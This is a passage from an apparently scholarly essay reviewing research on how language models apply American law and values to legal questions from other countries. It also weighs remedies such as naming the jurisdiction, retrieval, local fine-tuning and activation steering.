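Most of these comparisons group the United States with other rich or Western countries, so they reveal little about American values in particular. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) points to a way of separating American values from those of the other countries. In the World Values Survey, Australia and the Nordic countries lean towards self-expression, while the United States is closer to the end of the scale that stresses economic and physical security. Asking a model questions on which these countries disagree would show which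 of them it resembles.

*The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) reports a more specifically American result. Luther and Brown gave eight models a survey about work and other values. Five were closest to the United States, and two, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, were closest to Iran. When told to answer as French people would, all eight were still closer to American values than to French ones. However, the study compared the models with only six countries, so a model with Canadian or Australian values could easily have looked American.

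### Western values and human rights

A model whose values are less Western might also protect rights less. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?* (the acronym stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) tested for this trade-off in five older models. They asked the models questions from the World Values Survey, then used three models to judge whether each answer violated an article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One answer counted as a violation was agreement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man.

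Zhou and colleagues report that the less Western models, BLOOM and Qwen, were 2 to 4 per cent more likely to give answers that violated human rights. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of violations (11.9 per cent) and BLOOM the highest (15.6 per cent). But Qwen's rate (14.0 per cent) was almost the same as that of GPT-3.5 (13.9 per cent), the most Western of the five models. Measured against the human rights declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, GPT-3.5 did worst.

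Some of the violations are also doubtful. When asked in the survey how often officials prevent opposition candidates from running in "this country's elections", GPT-4 and BLOOM answered "fairly often". Zhou and colleagues counted this as a violation of political rights, but the answer is a claim about what happens, and someone who strongly supports free elections could give it.

In their results, each model violated economic, social and cultural rights about as often as political rights, with rates between 5.1 and 7.1 per cent for both. This differs from the ranking that Samway and colleagues found. The rates depend on which subjects the survey covers, so they are only weak evidence against that ranking.

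### Answers that change with the format

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that much of what researchers measure as a model's culture comes from the way they ask. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the presentation, reversing the order of the options in one test and asking for an option's number instead of its text in another. The answers often shifted by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human answers, which is 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could therefore seem to move from one country's opinions to another's because the researchers listed "disagree" first.

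Khan and colleagues also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. The model showed clear preferences when they made it choose between countries on a four-point scale, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that every time.

This is a serious objection to treating survey answers as a model's settled values, but it is weaker for legal questions. A court has to choose between the landowner near Cape Town and the families on her land, and someone asking how the case will end wants a prediction. A preference that appears only when the model has to choose could still affect that prediction.

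Samway and colleagues used a scale with a neutral point, and they ranked the two groups of rights from the free answers. Researchers could first check whether the numerical ratings produce the same ranking. A direct test of value import would name the country and ask about its law. For example, researchers could give a model the landowner's case under South African law and vary only how badly the families need somewhere to live. If the predicted outcome never changed, they could supply the South African constitutional provision on evictions and ask again, to find out whether the model was ranking property first or had not known the rule.

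## What reduces the errors

The errors need different remedies. Researchers have tested some of these on legal questions and others only on general knowledge and customs:

| Remedy | Errors it could correct | What researchers have tested it on |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the country in the question | Jurisdiction errors | Names, cities and customs, and a few legal rules |
| Asking users where they are | Jurisdiction errors | Proposed for legal questions, with little measurement |
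| Supplying the local law | Knowledge gaps and rule imports, perhaps framing and value imports | EU law, Korean fire-safety law, human rights cases |
| Further training on local law | Knowledge gaps, perhaps all three kinds of import | British and Indian judgments, Korean statutes, CrossLex |
| Changing the model's internal activations | Jurisdiction errors, perhaps framing and value imports | Names, cities and customs |

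### Naming the country

Users can easily specify the jurisdiction by adding a phrase such as "under German law" to a question. This can also bring out information that the model has learned but would not otherwise use. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) gives the example of pumpkins, which are mostly green in Japan. GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan.

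Seven models had to pick the more likely of two answers, one American and one local, such as two first names. They answered each question in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali with no country stated, and again in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey". Accuracy was usually more than 10 percentage points higher when the question stated the country. The largest gap was 68 points, for a small multilingual model on the Bengali questions.

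The two versions differ in language as well as in whether they state the country, so some of the gap may come from models handling English better. But adding a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, before the local-language question made the gap much smaller, so most of it probably came from the missing context. Many legal questions already contain such clues. A tenant who gives the rent in zloty may well get an answer based on Polish law without mentioning Poland.

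In the legal experiments, naming the place in the prompt did not eliminate errors. Curran and colleagues named the city in every prompt, partly so that models could take local ordinances into account, and still found errors in more than half of the replies about London and Sydney. Mor-Lan and colleagues named the country and still found American answers. Naming Sydney in a prompt does not give the model the contents of the New South Wales tenancy statute.

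Stating the country also led models to write short stories that were more alike and more stereotyped. In law, a model told that the user is in Egypt might similarly apply the classical Islamic rules on inheritance instead of the Egyptian statute. That is a guess, since Veselovsky and colleagues did not test legal advice.

### What a question costs

When a question depends heavily on local rules and the user has not named a country, Wang and Suresh recommend that the chatbot ask for one. If the chatbot answers before it knows the country, they want it to begin by stating which country's law it has assumed. They also warn that frequent questions are a burden, especially for newcomers who do not yet know the local terms. They have not tested these proposals. *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and Huang, 2025) describes a system in which users first select their location. The system then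 asks about other missing facts and offers answers to choose from.

Asking users which country they mean is worthwhile if the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the inconvenience of the question. Suppose a chatbot would guess the right country for 95 users in 100. Asking all of them would prevent five wrong guesses, or one for every 20 questions. At ten seconds per question, preventing one wrong guess would take a little over three minutes of users' time.

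Three minutes is very little for a question about a dismissal, though it may be too much for one about the shape of a stop sign. An employee in Germany normally has three weeks to challenge a dismissal in court. In most of the United States, employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, and an employee in Munich who reads only the American rule may let the German deadline pass.

Stating the assumption takes even less effort. "Assuming you work in Germany" is five words, and a user in Austria can correct it. When grading, Ceron and colleagues penalise an answer based on American law only if it doesn't mention that basis. But the statement helps only people who notice it, and they then have to ask again. I would have a chatbot state its assumption when little is at stake or the clues all point to one country, and ask when the clues are weak and a deadline or a lot of money depends on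 the answer. Language alone is a weak clue, as the Chinese-speaking tenant in San Francisco shows. If the chatbot can store the user's answer, it needs to ask only once.

Current models can be good at questioning clients. In the consultations that Zhang and colleagues staged, GPT-5.5 scored 0.898 out of 1 for covering the facts of the Chinese cases. But their prompt named the governing law, so the test does not show whether a model would ask which law applies.

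### Where the user lives and which law applies

The user's location does not always settle which law applies. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, explain that a judge in a cross-border case first decides whether the court has authority to hear it and then which country's law governs the dispute. The European Union has a separate regulation for each step, Brussels I Recast and Rome I.

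Besides asking where the user is, a chatbot needs to ask where the other party is and whether the contract chooses a law. Suppose the Munich company bought its machine from an American seller under a contract that says New York law applies. A German court would normally respect that choice, so the answer about New York law, which was a jurisdiction error in the earlier example, would now be correct. A chatbot that asked only where the user was would give a wrong answer instead.

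Even within one country, the system has to find the version of the law in force when the events occurred and check whether a special rule displaces the general one, as section 348 HGB does for merchants. Asking about location would not reveal that the seller is a merchant.

Linna and Linna expect search tools to find the relevant regulations, but they think AI systems may struggle with concepts that leave room for judgment, such as a person's habitual residence or the place where damage occurred. Dividing the work between several AI agents, with one deciding on the court and another on the governing law, would not remove this difficulty, because each agent would still have to interpret the rules. Their argument rests on legal analysis rather than an experiment.

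### Giving the model the law

Retrieval is the natural remedy for a knowledge gap or an outdated rule. It can also correct a rule import if the model follows the retrieved text over what it learned in training. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that models follow such text even when the text is wrong.

The researchers used 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU legal act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without documents, with the two relevant acts, and with altered versions of them. The alterations changed details such as dates, territorial scope or which provision takes priority. The prompt allowed models to disregard material that seemed misleading. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of the seven models:

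| Model | No documents | Correct documents | Altered documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

The correct documents added 27 to 30 points for the two strongest models. With altered documents, those models scored below the 25 per cent expected from random guessing, so the false details must have led them to particular wrong answers. Altering only a fifth of the material also did harm, as GPT-OSS 20B got 53.9 per cent right without documents but 35.7 per cent with the partly altered ones.

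Molfetta and colleagues see this as excessive deference to authority. That may be too harsh, because a model with no other source can check a date in a regulation only against its memory. Retrieval is supposed to make the model rely on the document when it conflicts with the model's memory. If the model remembers an American rule and the document contains the German one, the same deference produces the right answer.

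Retrieval can itself cause a rule import if the search returns the wrong law. A model that receives a Californian statute in reply to a German question will probably follow it. Molfetta and colleagues did not test this, since they altered EU documents and never substituted another country's law.

Giving a model the relevant statute may not be enough to stop it from framing a legal question in American terms. The closest evidence comes from the freedom of assembly cases, where supplying the European Court's tests and precedents improved the models' reasoning, but no one counted how often the models used American tests. There is even less evidence on what stops models from importing American values.

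### Statutes that refer to other statutes

Finding the right provision is often difficult because one statute leaves a definition to another. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in South Korean fire-safety law. In one real inquiry, someone asked the National Fire Agency whether an open-air corridor counts towards the floor area used to decide whether a floor is legally "windowless". The fire-safety decree defines a windowless floor but refers to a decree under the Building Act for how to calculate the area.

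The researchers split 131 statutes and regulations into 4,467 passages, recorded which passages cite each other, and tested several search methods on 876 inquiries of this kind. A search for shared words found only 23 per cent of the relevant passages in its first ten results. Two programs that compare meanings found 49 and 54 per cent. Following citations from the best results to other passages raised the first program's figure to 53 per cent, a useful gain, but the second's only to 55 per cent.

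The CrossLex search by Yang and colleagues also relied on shared words, so the poor result for word matching supports the suspicion that the search missed the right provisions.

Chae and colleagues also wrote multiple-choice questions that require two linked passages. Qwen3 32B answered 86 per cent correctly when it had both passages. When they withheld one passage and added the option "cannot be determined", Qwen3 32B chose that option only 54 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 72 per cent of the time. On a question about German law, a model that replaces a missing passage from memory could use an American definition.

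### Training on local law

Further training changes what a model does by default, so it could in principle correct imported American framing and values as well as fill gaps in knowledge. In an early example, models produced American text about British cases. In *Questioning Biases in Case Judgment Summaries*, Deroy and Maity (2023) tested a summarising program called LegLED on 100 judgments of the UK Supreme Court and 100 of the Indian Supreme Court. LegLED's developers had trained it on 2,700 complaints and announcements about American litigation.

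In both sets, LegLED wrote "United States" more often than other models. It also imitated the style of its training documents. When it summarized a judgment about alleged discrimination in the Northern Irish police, it used the wording of a press release, writing that the Chief Constable's office "to-day announced that it has concluded ..."

After further training on 693 British judgments and their summaries, LegLED wrote "United States" less often in its summaries of British cases. Deroy and Maity repeat this claim when they discuss the Indian judgments, but their charts for those judgments show a version trained on Indian cases, so the effect of British training is clear only for the British ones. Counting country names is also a crude measure, because the British judgments themselves mention the United States fairly often and a summary can import an American rule without naming the country.

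LegLED's problem arose from training on one country's law, so this remedy could cause similar errors. A model trained heavily on Turkish law might bring Turkish rules into answers about Germany. Developers also worry about catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities during further training. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a project on Turkish law, tries to prevent this by moving gradually from general text to complex legal documents and by repeating some of the first phase's academic legal writing in the second.

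Fine-tuning clearly improved citations in CrossLex, but Chae and colleagues found a drawback when they trained two Qwen models further on legal text. Both models became more accurate when given either no passages or complete ones. When a passage was missing, however, they were less willing to say that the answer could not be determined. Some of the answers they gave instead may have been right, because a model could have learned the missing definition in training, though the benchmark would still mark them wrong. Even so, a user cannot tell such an answer from a confident guess.

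### Sharing knowledge between languages

A model may learn section 348 HGB from German websites but fail to use it when the question is in English. Cross-lingual alignment is meant to solve this by making the model process the same content similarly in every language. This is a drawback for questions that should have different answers in different languages, such as what number to call in an emergency.

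*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) tested four alignment methods on a Gemma model with 12 billion parameters in six languages, including Greek, Korean and Arabic. All four methods generally raised the model's scores on Global MMLU, by 0.3 to 2.3 points on average, but they all lowered its scores on questions about local customs with the country's name removed. One method raised the first score by 1.9 points and lowered the second by 3.4.

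The trade-off could be worse for law than these figures suggest. Han and colleagues treat Global MMLU as a test of universal knowledge, but it includes American bar questions. Unless they left those out, part of the gain may come from models applying American law more reliably when answering in Greek. The losses are on questions that name no country, so they are evidence about jurisdiction errors, not rule imports.

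### Steering

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Steering changes these numbers while the model is answering, without retraining it. Veselovsky and colleagues recorded the activations for prompts that stated the user's country and for the same prompts without it. The average difference between the two is the steering vector, *v*. They then added a multiple of it to the activations *h* at one layer:

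*new h = h + αv*

The number α sets the strength of the change. These are the percentages of local answers that Gemma 2 9B gave:

| Questions about | No country stated | No country stated, with steering | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 42.6 | 79.7 | 100.0 |
| First names | 60.7 | 73.7 | 90.9 |
| Culture, written by a model | 55.7 | 60.6 | 78.6 |
| Culture, from an existing benchmark | 75.2 | 76.9 | 86.0 |

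Steering recovered about two thirds of the gap for questions about cities but only about a sixth for the existing benchmark. Questions about legal rules are probably more like those about culture, where steering helped least. Stating the country worked better than steering in every group, though the steered stories were less stereotyped.

Han and colleagues used steering to repair some of the damage from alignment. Steering worked best at layer 20 of the model's 48 layers for shared knowledge, and at layer 28 for local knowledge. Steering towards English at layer 20 and towards the local culture at layer 28 improved both scores. It also reduced the share of non-English questions that the model gave a British or American answer to, by up to 4 per cent. But the aligned models never fully returned to the original model's level on this measure.

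Neither team tested legal questions. A vector that Veselovsky and colleagues derived from first names also worked for cities and customs, which suggests that it represents a broad association with a country. Such a vector may move an answer from American to German law, but it is unlikely to distinguish German law from Austrian law, or section 343 from section 348. It could also push a model away from an American rule that the target country has adopted.

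Users of commercial chatbots cannot change a model's activations, but they can name the country in their question. Steering would be more useful against framing imports, which can occur even when the question names the country. To test this, researchers could give a model the Munich contract and both German provisions, with and without steering, and have German lawyers record which legal test it applies.
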